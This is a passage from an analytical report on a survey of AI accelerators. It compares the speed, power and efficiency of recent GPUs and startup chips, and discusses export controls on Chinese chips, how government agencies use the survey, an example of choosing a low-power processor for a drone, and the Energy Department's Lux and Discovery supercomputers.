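The survey lists the equivalent B200 server at 35 million GOPS and 14,300 watts, again counting multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Its dense speed is 18 million GOPS, or 1,260 per watt, so the B200 and Rubin servers are about equally efficient in fp16. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives a higher planning figure for power, about 225 kilowatts for a rack of eight Rubin servers, or 28 kilowatts each. At that power, the Rubin server's efficiency would fall to 1,140 GOPS per watt.

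For the MI455X, the team would have to wait or estimate. AMD has not disclosed the power, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), which puts it somewhere above 2 kilowatts. The same article gives a Helios rack upwards of 245 kilowatts. Dividing that by 72 GPUs gives a rough ceiling:

245,000 ÷ 72 = 3,400 W

This figure includes each GPU's share of the processors, network and cooling in the rack, so the GPU alone should draw much less. The MI455X therefore belongs at 5 million GOPS and between 2,000 and 3,400 watts, which is 1.5 to 2.5 TOPS per watt. That range covers less than a quarter of a decade on the horizontal power axis, so the survey could still be used to sort devices by use.

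The spreadsheet has the same sparsity problem with AMD as with NVIDIA. It lists the MI355X at 5 million GOPS in fp16, twice its dense speed. If the team enters the MI455X's dense speed, the new chip will appear exactly as fast as the old one, although ServeTheHome reports that AMD doubled the peak speed in most formats and quadrupled it in fp8 and fp4. The team needs a consistent rule on sparsity before it adds this generation.

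Microsoft's Maia 200 is the simplest case, because Microsoft publishes both its performance and its power. The chip's 5 million GOPS in fp8 at 750 watts works out to 6.7 TOPS per watt, close to Rubin's 7.6 in the same format. Adding it would also return Microsoft to the survey's table, where the company last appeared with Brainwave.

### From 300 watts to 2,300

In 2019, Reuther and colleagues attributed the cluster of cards between 200 and 300 watts to the power limit of a standard PCI slot. NVIDIA's main data center GPUs now far exceed that limit.

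| GPU | Year | Peak power (W) | Dense fp16 speed (TOPS) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 300 | 125 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 400 | 312 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 700 | 990 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2024 | 1,000 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 1.7 |

Power rose about 18% a year from the V100 to the H100 and 35% a year from the H100 to Rubin. Over the whole period, speed rose 32-fold:

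7.7 (power) × 4.2 (efficiency) = 32

On a logarithmic scale, the extra power accounts for nearly 60% of the gain in fp16. The share is smaller for users who can move to shorter formats. Going from fp16 on a V100 to fp8 on a Rubin gives 140 times the peak speed for the same 7.7-fold increase in power.

Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA raised Rubin's power by 500 watts. Operators of very large data centers have reason to accept the extra heat because, the site explains, they care more about the speed of a server or rack than of one GPU. If each GPU does more, a job needs fewer of them and sends less data over the network. A higher power limit also lets NVIDIA use more of the chips it makes, because it can run the weaker ones at a higher voltage instead of switching off parts of them.

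These products are also no longer cards in the 2019 sense. The MI455X is a module that needs direct liquid cooling, and AMD puts only four in each tray of a Helios rack. A Rubin draws 2,300 watts, more than NVIDIA's DGX Station, a workstation with four V100s that the survey lists at 1,500 watts. Power alone would put the Rubin among the survey's data center systems. Its fp16 speed is also about twice that of the DGX-2, a 10,000-watt server with sixteen GPUs that was near the top of the early charts.

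Ordinary plug-in cards have changed much less. The survey lists NVIDIA's L4 at 72 watts and a PCI version of the H100 at 350. It lists the RNGD, an inference card from the South Korean startup FuriosaAI, at 150 watts, but the card draws 180 according to Martin, so the survey's efficiency figure for it should drop from 3.4 to 2.8 TOPS per watt. A buyer with an air-cooled server room can still choose among new accelerators, although not the fastest ones.

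Peak power also overstates what a large site has to supply. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 Rubins:

100,000,000 W ÷ 40,000 = 2,500 W for each GPU

If every GPU drew 2,300 watts at once, only 200 watts per GPU would remain for the CPUs, switches and cooling. Hashrate Index puts a 72-GPU rack at 190 to 230 kilowatts, which is already 2,600 to 3,200 watts per GPU. NVIDIA must therefore expect the GPUs to run below their peak, at least at sites using the power settings the plan assumes.

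Rubin Ultra, the next step up, is due in 2027. Peake describes it as a package of four dies, in 600-kilowatt racks called NVL576. If the 576 counts dies, a rack has 144 packages, and each accounts for about 4,200 watts of the rack's power.

### Startups that came and went

Closures began soon after the first chart, when Wave Computing folded and Intel dropped Nervana. The 2025 paper recorded several more. AMD acquired the staff of Untether AI, a Canadian company, and Untether began to wind down. Esperanto was also winding down, and nearly all its employees had found other work. AlphaICs no longer appeared to be in business. Cornami had switched to homomorphic encryption, which lets computers process data without decrypting it.

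The survey's data give little hint that these companies were in trouble.

| Company | Device | Precision | Peak speed (GOPS) | Peak power (W) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Nervana | Spring Crest | fp16 | 120,000 | 210 | 0.57 |
| Untether AI | tsunAImi | int8 | 2,000,000 | 400 | 5.0 |
| Esperanto | ET-SoC-1 | int8 | 500,000 | 120 | 4.2 |
| AlphaICs | RAP-E | int8 | 30,000 | 3 | 10 |
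| Groq | First-generation card | int8 | 820,000 | 300 | 2.7 |

All four int8 devices have higher advertised efficiency than NVIDIA's A100, which reaches 1.6 TOPS per watt in int8. Spring Crest was likewise ahead of the V100 in fp16. A good position on the chart evidently did not protect a company. The chart uses advertised peaks, and some of the devices may have reached only a small fraction of these peaks on real networks. The chart also leaves out software, price and whether a company could get enough chips made, which all matter to customers.

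NVIDIA made a licensing deal with Groq and hired many of its staff, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Peake calls the deal an "acquihire", an acquisition made largely to hire people. AMD's deal with Untether also brought in staff, but Untether's product was discontinued, while Groq's became part of NVIDIA's range. The next edition of the survey could therefore list NVIDIA under tensor arrays as well as GPUs.

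The 2025 paper named Groq, Cerebras and AMD as significant competitors to NVIDIA. Cerebras is still independent. Martin reports that it went public in 2026 and is selling a new system, the CS-4, which contains three wafers instead of one. Because the survey plots each machine as a single point, the CS-4's improvement over the CS-3 will look larger than the improvement per wafer.

Large companies abandon designs too. Intel canceled its Ponte Vecchio line of GPUs after delivering the Aurora supercomputer, and the 2025 paper linked the decision to the good reception of Intel's Gaudi accelerators. But by December 2025, Intel had confirmed that it would discontinue Gaudi too once its next GPUs arrived, according to Introl.

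New companies keep replacing the ones that leave. In an article from the fall of 2026, Reuther told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that he was still surprised to see another five to ten startups win funding and announce accelerators each year. He said six had announced their first accelerators in the past few months, but the article doesn't name them.

The startups in Martin's list of the year's notable chips, Axelera, Cerebras, d-Matrix and FuriosaAI, can't be among the six because they were all in the 2025 table already. Taalas, a Toronto company, unveiled its first chip in February 2026, but that may be too early for Reuther's count. The chip has a single language model built into its circuits, so it would be the first entry in the survey's ASIC class.

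His rate of five to ten startups a year would have added 35 to 70 companies from 2018 to 2025 to those that already existed. The 2025 table lists 49 companies. Of these, 16 are large, established firms such as Google, Toshiba and Texas Instruments, and the other 33 are mostly startups or companies that recently were. Some of the 33, including Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore, are older than the survey, so the table may include well under half of the newcomers if the true rate is near ten.

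Not all the missing companies failed. Some never published a peak speed and power, and others may have sold their designs for use inside other chips, as AImotive does, which is why the team removed it in 2025. Companies in the table may also no longer be independent. SoftBank, for example, bought Graphcore in 2024. The survey is good evidence that companies keep entering the market, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the team has no list of every startup that tried.

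### Export controls and the survey's Chinese chips

Several rows in the table exist because of US export rules. The paper describes NVIDIA's A800, H800 and H20 as "detuned" versions of the A100, H100 and H200 for sale under those rules. The H800 and H100 have the same peak performance, but the spreadsheet lists the H800 at 989,000 GOPS and rounds the H100 to a million.

The first US export rules, from October 2022, covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA therefore slowed the links on the chips it sold to China and kept the arithmetic speed the same. The chart doesn't include link speed, so it doesn't show what Chinese buyers lost.

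In October 2023 the US government replaced this test with one based largely on peak speed. It multiplies a chip's peak TOPS by the number of bits in the format:

H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The export rule's main limit is 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. The rule ended sales of the H800 to China and led NVIDIA to design the H20. It limited almost the same quantity that the survey plots on its vertical axis. It did not limit memory, which the survey also leaves out, so the H20 remained a good chip for generating text. In April 2025 the government began to require licenses for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory or link bandwidth.

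The spreadsheet makes the gap in peak performance between the H20 and the H200 look larger than it is. It lists the H200 at up to 1.98 million GOPS in fp16, a figure that includes sparsity, so the H20 appears to have about 7% of the H200's peak. Without sparsity, the H20 has 15% of the H200's peak, the same as for the H100.

According to Reuther and colleagues, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C keep the core design of the original 910, now called the 910A, but export restrictions forced Huawei to move manufacturing from TSMC in Taiwan to the Chinese company SMIC. In 2025, however, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, found TSMC-made dies in some 910Cs.

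| Chip | Peak fp16 speed in the survey (GOPS) | Peak power (W) | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | 320,000 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Ascend 910B | 200,000 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Ascend 910C | 256,000 | 600 | 0.43 |

The table's figure for the 910C is almost certainly too low, which makes efficiency appear to fall by half after the move to SMIC. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system has 384 of these chips, and SemiAnalysis put its total at 300 petaflops in bf16, or about 780,000 GOPS per chip. At 600 watts, the 910C would reach 1.3 TOPS per watt, close to the H100's 1.4. An analyst who used the survey's row to judge the effect of export controls would underestimate the chip by a factor of three.

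Huawei's next generation is called the Ascend 950, not the 920 that the team expected. Huawei announced two versions in September 2025. The 950PR is for reading prompts and making recommendations, and its speeds and bandwidth are in the first table above. The 950DT, planned for the end of 2026, is for generating answers and training, and has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

In fp8, the 950PR has about 3.4 times the H20's peak speed but 40% of its memory bandwidth. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the H20 would answer a single user about 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR, although the 950PR would be far above it on the survey's chart.

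## 2026: how the survey is used in research and government purchasing

Errors like the one in the Ascend 910C row matter more if officials rely on the survey when buying hardware, and Reuther says they do. He told MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the fall of 2026 that the survey had helped "many sponsors and government colleagues" make better decisions about research and acquisitions. He also called it very valuable for deciding which GPUs the LLSC should consider for its own computers. *Laboratory Study Compares Machine Learning Accelerator Technologies* (2023), a Bulletin article also from the laboratory, credits his work with helping the LLSC advise the Defense Department on which accelerators to use.

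The laboratory makes all these claims without naming an agency, a purchase or a decision that the survey changed. No government report, procurement document or program paper is known to cite the survey. Reuther's claim could still be true, since agencies keep many purchasing documents private and advice given in a meeting leaves no citation.

At least one government team collected its own data on AI chips. In *China's Bid To Lead Artificial Intelligence Chip Development within the Decade*, Gullett and Bleykhman (2020) compared Chinese and American chips for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They worked largely from makers' datasheets, and the sources for their performance tables don't include the survey. Their tables have rows for memory and measured speed on ResNet-50, neither of which is in the survey's spreadsheet, but many of the cells are blank. The comparison came out only a year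 after the first survey paper, so it is weak evidence about the survey's use since then.

The two datasets also differ in places. Gullett and Bleykhman list NVIDIA's T4 card at 70 watts, while the survey lists it at 150. Using 70 watts raises the T4's efficiency from 0.9 to 1.9 TOPS per watt, which moves it across the 1 TOPS-per-watt diagonal.

Use outside government is easier to find. In the 2021 note accompanying MIT Lincoln Laboratory's public data, Reuther wrote that the team had received "numerous requests" for its datasets. Someone has since copied the files to another GitHub account. Gradient Flow's *One Simple Graphic* used one of the papers to update a list of accelerator companies that its author had first compiled in 2018. That shows the survey is useful as a directory, but not that anyone bought a chip because of the survey's speed and power figures.

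### The laboratory's own computers

The LLSC has bought NVIDIA GPUs for both of its recent large AI systems. MIT News reported in 2019 that TX-GAIA, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), combined nearly 900 Intel processors with 900 NVIDIA GPUs. Its successor, TX-GAIN, came online in the summer of 2025 with more than 600 NVIDIA GPUs. MIT News announced TX-GAIN in October 2025 in *Lincoln Lab unveils the most powerful AI supercomputer at any US university*.

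MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives TX-GAIN's peak as two "AI exaflops", or two million TOPS, but doesn't name the GPU model or the number format. Dividing by 600 gives

2,000,000 TOPS ÷ 600 = 3,333 TOPS per GPU

The survey's spreadsheet lists one version of NVIDIA's H200 at 1,670 TOPS in fp16 with sparsity. Its fp8 speed with sparsity would be twice that, 3,340 TOPS, which is very close to the speed per card implied by TX-GAIN's advertised peak. If TX-GAIN uses these cards, its fp16 peak without sparsity is only about half an exaflop, a quarter of the advertised figure.

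The TX-GAIN announcement doesn't mention the survey, but Jeremy Kepner, who heads the LLSC, is one of the survey's authors, so its findings very likely played a part. The latest published edition at the time was from 2023, but the team would also have had newer data from Reuther's daily searches.

Reuther's claim about the LLSC's purchases is also fairly narrow, because he spoke of choosing among GPUs, not between GPUs and other designs. The center has good reason to stay with GPUs. Its thousands of users run many different programs and often change them, so they would lose a lot of time on hardware that takes minutes or hours to reprogram. They have simulated aircraft encounters for collision-avoidance systems and trained models for autonomous navigation. On TX-GAIN, they also model proteins for biological defense and look for anomalies in network traffic.

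### Why defense buyers need low-power chips

In a data center, an accelerator that draws another 30 watts adds a little to the electricity bill. On a drone, it shortens the flight. Suppose a small drone needs 300 watts to hover and carries a 150-watt-hour battery, enough for 30 minutes. A 30-watt processor cuts the flight to

150 ÷ (300 + 30) = 0.45 hours, or about 27 minutes

and its weight, along with that of any heat sink, cuts it further. Engineers call these limits SWaP, for size, weight and power. In 2021 Reuther and colleagues gave them as a reason for comparing accelerators in the first place.

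Sending the work to a data center would save power on board, but the drone would depend on its radio link. An uncompressed high-definition video stream at 30 images per second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second. Compression can shrink that roughly a hundredfold, but hills, distance or an enemy's jamming can still cut the link. The drone might also wait half a second for an answer, and at 20 meters per second it would fly 10 meters in that time. If the drone finds the objects itself, it only has to send their positions, which take up very little data, and it can keep working when the link fails.

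Satellites have the same problem. Gullett and Bleykhman describe a European Space Agency mission in 2020 with a camera that takes far more pictures than are worth sending to Earth. An Intel Movidius Myriad 2, an earlier relative of the chip in the Compute Stick that the survey team tested, discards the cloudy ones on board and needs less than a watt. Chips in space must also resist radiation, which the survey doesn't cover. According to the same report, hardened parts are generally half as fast as ordinary ones and many times as expensive. An ordinary chip may be good enough for a short mission in low orbit.

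### Choosing a 30-watt processor for a drone

Suppose an agency wants a small drone to find vehicles in the video from two cameras, each taking 30 images per second. The processor may draw at most 30 watts. If the network needs 100 billion operations per image, the processor must deliver

2 × 30 × 100 billion = 6 trillion operations per second, or 6 TOPS

Accelerators run well below their peak, so the buyer assumes 20% utilization, near the low end of the recounted 2021 figures, and looks for a peak of at least 30 TOPS. The buyer then keeps only the points on the survey's chart that are left of 30 watts and above 30,000 GOPS.

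The 2025 file in *CSV spreadsheets and other material for AI accelerator survey papers* has 180 rows. Of these, 65 are at or below 30 watts, and only eight of those reach 30 TOPS.

| Device | Form factor | Peak speed (TOPS) | Peak power (W) | Company's country | What the buyer would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AImotive aiWare3 | Chip | 100 | 25 | Hungary | A design for use in other chips, not a product |
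| AlphaICs RAP-E | Chip | 30 | 3 | United States | Company apparently closed |
| Axelera test core | Chip | 39 | 2.8 | Netherlands | A test chip from 2022 |
| Cornami | Chip | 419 | 30 | United States | Speed from simulations; company changed business |
| Mythic M1108 | Chip | 35 | 4 | United States | Analog; the network must fit on the chip |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier | System | 32 | 30 | United States | No power to spare |
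| NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX | System | 50 | 25 | United States | Meets both limits |
| Qualcomm RB6 | System | 200 | 30 | United States | Power figure needs checking |

The buyer can rule out four of the eight, including three that Reuther and colleagues removed from the 2025 paper. The Axelera row describes a test chip, so the buyer would have to ask the company about its current products. Mythic's 4-watt figure is attractive, but it covers only the bare chip, and the drone would also need a host processor and memory.

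The efficiency in the Qualcomm row, 6.7 TOPS per watt, looks too high. The spreadsheet lists the RB6 at 30 watts, the same as the older RB5, although it lists the RB6 as 13 times as fast. The extra speed probably comes from an added accelerator, which would need power of its own. The RB6 figure is also for a whole system, yet it is higher than the 5.3 TOPS per watt of Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 card by itself.

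The chart quickly cuts 180 rows to eight, and a little reading cuts those to about four. The Orin NX is the safest starting point. But the filter can discard good devices because it relies on a guess of 20% utilization. In the survey's 2021 data, NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier NX processed 1,165 images per second on ResNet-50. At 8.2 billion operations per image, that is 9.6 TOPS, or 45% of its peak of 21. If it did as well on the drone's network, it would be fast enough at half the allowed power. At 45% utilization, the buyer would need a peak of only 13 TOPS, and the list would double to 16 rows.

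The Hailo-8 is at an even greater disadvantage because the survey lists its measured speed, 2.7 TOPS, instead of its peak. Counting each multiply-add as two operations raises the measured figure to 5.5 TOPS at 9.3 watts, which is nearly the speed the drone needs.

The most important missing fact is therefore how fast each candidate runs the agency's own network at the required image size and accuracy. In the 2019 bench test, two small devices ran at less than 3% of their specified peaks. At 3% of its peak, the Orin NX would deliver 1.5 TOPS and be too slow. Benchmarks such as MLPerf can help, but testing a borrowed development kit on a day of recorded video would be more informative. The same test should measure power, preferably in a hot enclosure, because processors slow down when they overheat.

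The next consideration is memory, which the spreadsheet doesn't list. A detection network with 50 million 8-bit weights needs only 50 megabytes, plus room for the images. If the agency later wants the drone to describe a scene in words, it could use a model with four billion 4-bit weights, which needs two gigabytes. That model would fit in the memory of many small computers but not on the M1108, which holds a little over 100 million weights, judging by its tile count.

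Software may cost more than the processor. A team that trained its network on NVIDIA GPUs can move it to a Jetson with familiar tools, while another company's compiler may not support every layer of the network. The buyer also needs a price, a delivery date and a promise that the part will stay on sale for the life of the drone, none of which the survey records. The AGX Xavier is a generation older than the Orin NX, so the agency should ask how long it can still get spares.

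The 2025 spreadsheet gives a country for each product, which the 2023 version did not. None of the eight devices is Chinese, which matters because US law restricts Chinese drones and several kinds of Chinese drone parts in defense purchases. But the column usually gives the company's home country rather than the place of manufacture, so an agency worried about a blockade of Taiwan would learn little from the label "USA". Gullett and Bleykhman estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 70% of the AI chip market they reviewed, and TSMC made all the NVIDIA and Intel training and inference chips in their comparison.

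### Independent advice based on makers' figures

Reuther argues that Lincoln Laboratory should be an "unbiased technical advisor" on AI hardware. The laboratory is well placed for this. Its *2024 Annual Report* describes it as a federally funded research and development center. Federal rules require such centers to work objectively and without conflicts of interest. The laboratory doesn't sell accelerators, so it gains nothing if an agency chooses one company over another. It also works on sensors and embedded computing, and its radar and surveillance engineers can explain what a chip has to do in the field.

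Agencies need such advice because sellers choose flattering comparisons, as NVIDIA and AMD do with their peak speeds. A small program office may have no one who knows that one company's figure includes sparsity and another's doesn't. The survey puts startups and large companies on the same chart and cites references that a seller can dispute.

But independent advisers still depend on the companies when the companies supply the numbers. The spreadsheet's power figure for Alibaba's Hanguang 800 card, 157.126 watts, is strangely exact. Gullett and Bleykhman list an efficiency of 500 images per second per watt for this card, and the survey's own speed of 314,252 GOPS is 78,563 images per second at four billion operations each:

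78,563 ÷ 500 = 157.126 W

The team evidently calculated the "peak power" from an advertised efficiency, so a buyer learns nothing from the row that Alibaba had not already claimed.

Government testing can reduce this dependence. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes testbeds at seven national laboratories, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes. One is a SambaNova machine at Lawrence Livermore. The survey could not plot SambaNova's hardware in 2021, but researchers at the laboratory can measure the machine's speed and power themselves. Testing is slow and expensive, and no agency could test everything in the survey's table, so it makes more sense to use the survey to choose a few candidates to test.

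Gaps between editions also leave users with old data. No paper appeared in 2024, so the 2023 data remained the latest for two years. That file lists Enflame's T10 card at less than a millionth of one GOPS and gives no speed for Intel's Gaudi2. The 2025 file corrects the T10's speed to 80,000 GOPS and lists the Gaudi2 at 432,000. The team also has to wait for a release review before it can post new data. By December 2026, a buyer using the published file was working with information from the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's database can fill some of the gap, though mostly for data center chips.

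### The Energy Department's Lux system

Large government deals can involve many other considerations, as with Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The Energy Department announced in October 2025 that Lux would use AMD CPUs, networking and MI355X GPUs.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) emphasizes speed of delivery. The department said investing jointly with companies would cut the time to set up a supercomputer from years to months, and that both sides would share the computing power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) also cited the partners' record, including their delivery of Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass one exaflop. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, mentioned performance and energy efficiency, but the announcement doesn't compare the MI355X with any other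 company's chip.

It is also unclear how far Lux counts as a purchase. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Oak Ridge would host the machines and the companies would pay for the hardware and software. The department says both sides are investing, and puts the total at more than $1 billion for Lux and a second system, Discovery. If AMD pays for much of the hardware, a small difference in TOPS per watt is unlikely to determine the choice of hardware.

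The department planned to deploy Lux in early 2026. Lux first appeared on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers that November, in 14th place, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). It may still have been deployed on time, since a machine can be in use before its owners submit a result. The ranking is also a poor guide to performance on AI work, because TOP500 uses a test in 64-bit arithmetic.

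Discovery, due in 2028, is closer to an ordinary purchase. The department chose it by comparing bids in a competitive procurement, so a neutral hardware survey could in principle have helped. But HPE will build Discovery with AMD's MI430X, and in the summer of 2025 the survey team was still waiting for that chip's peak speed and power figures.
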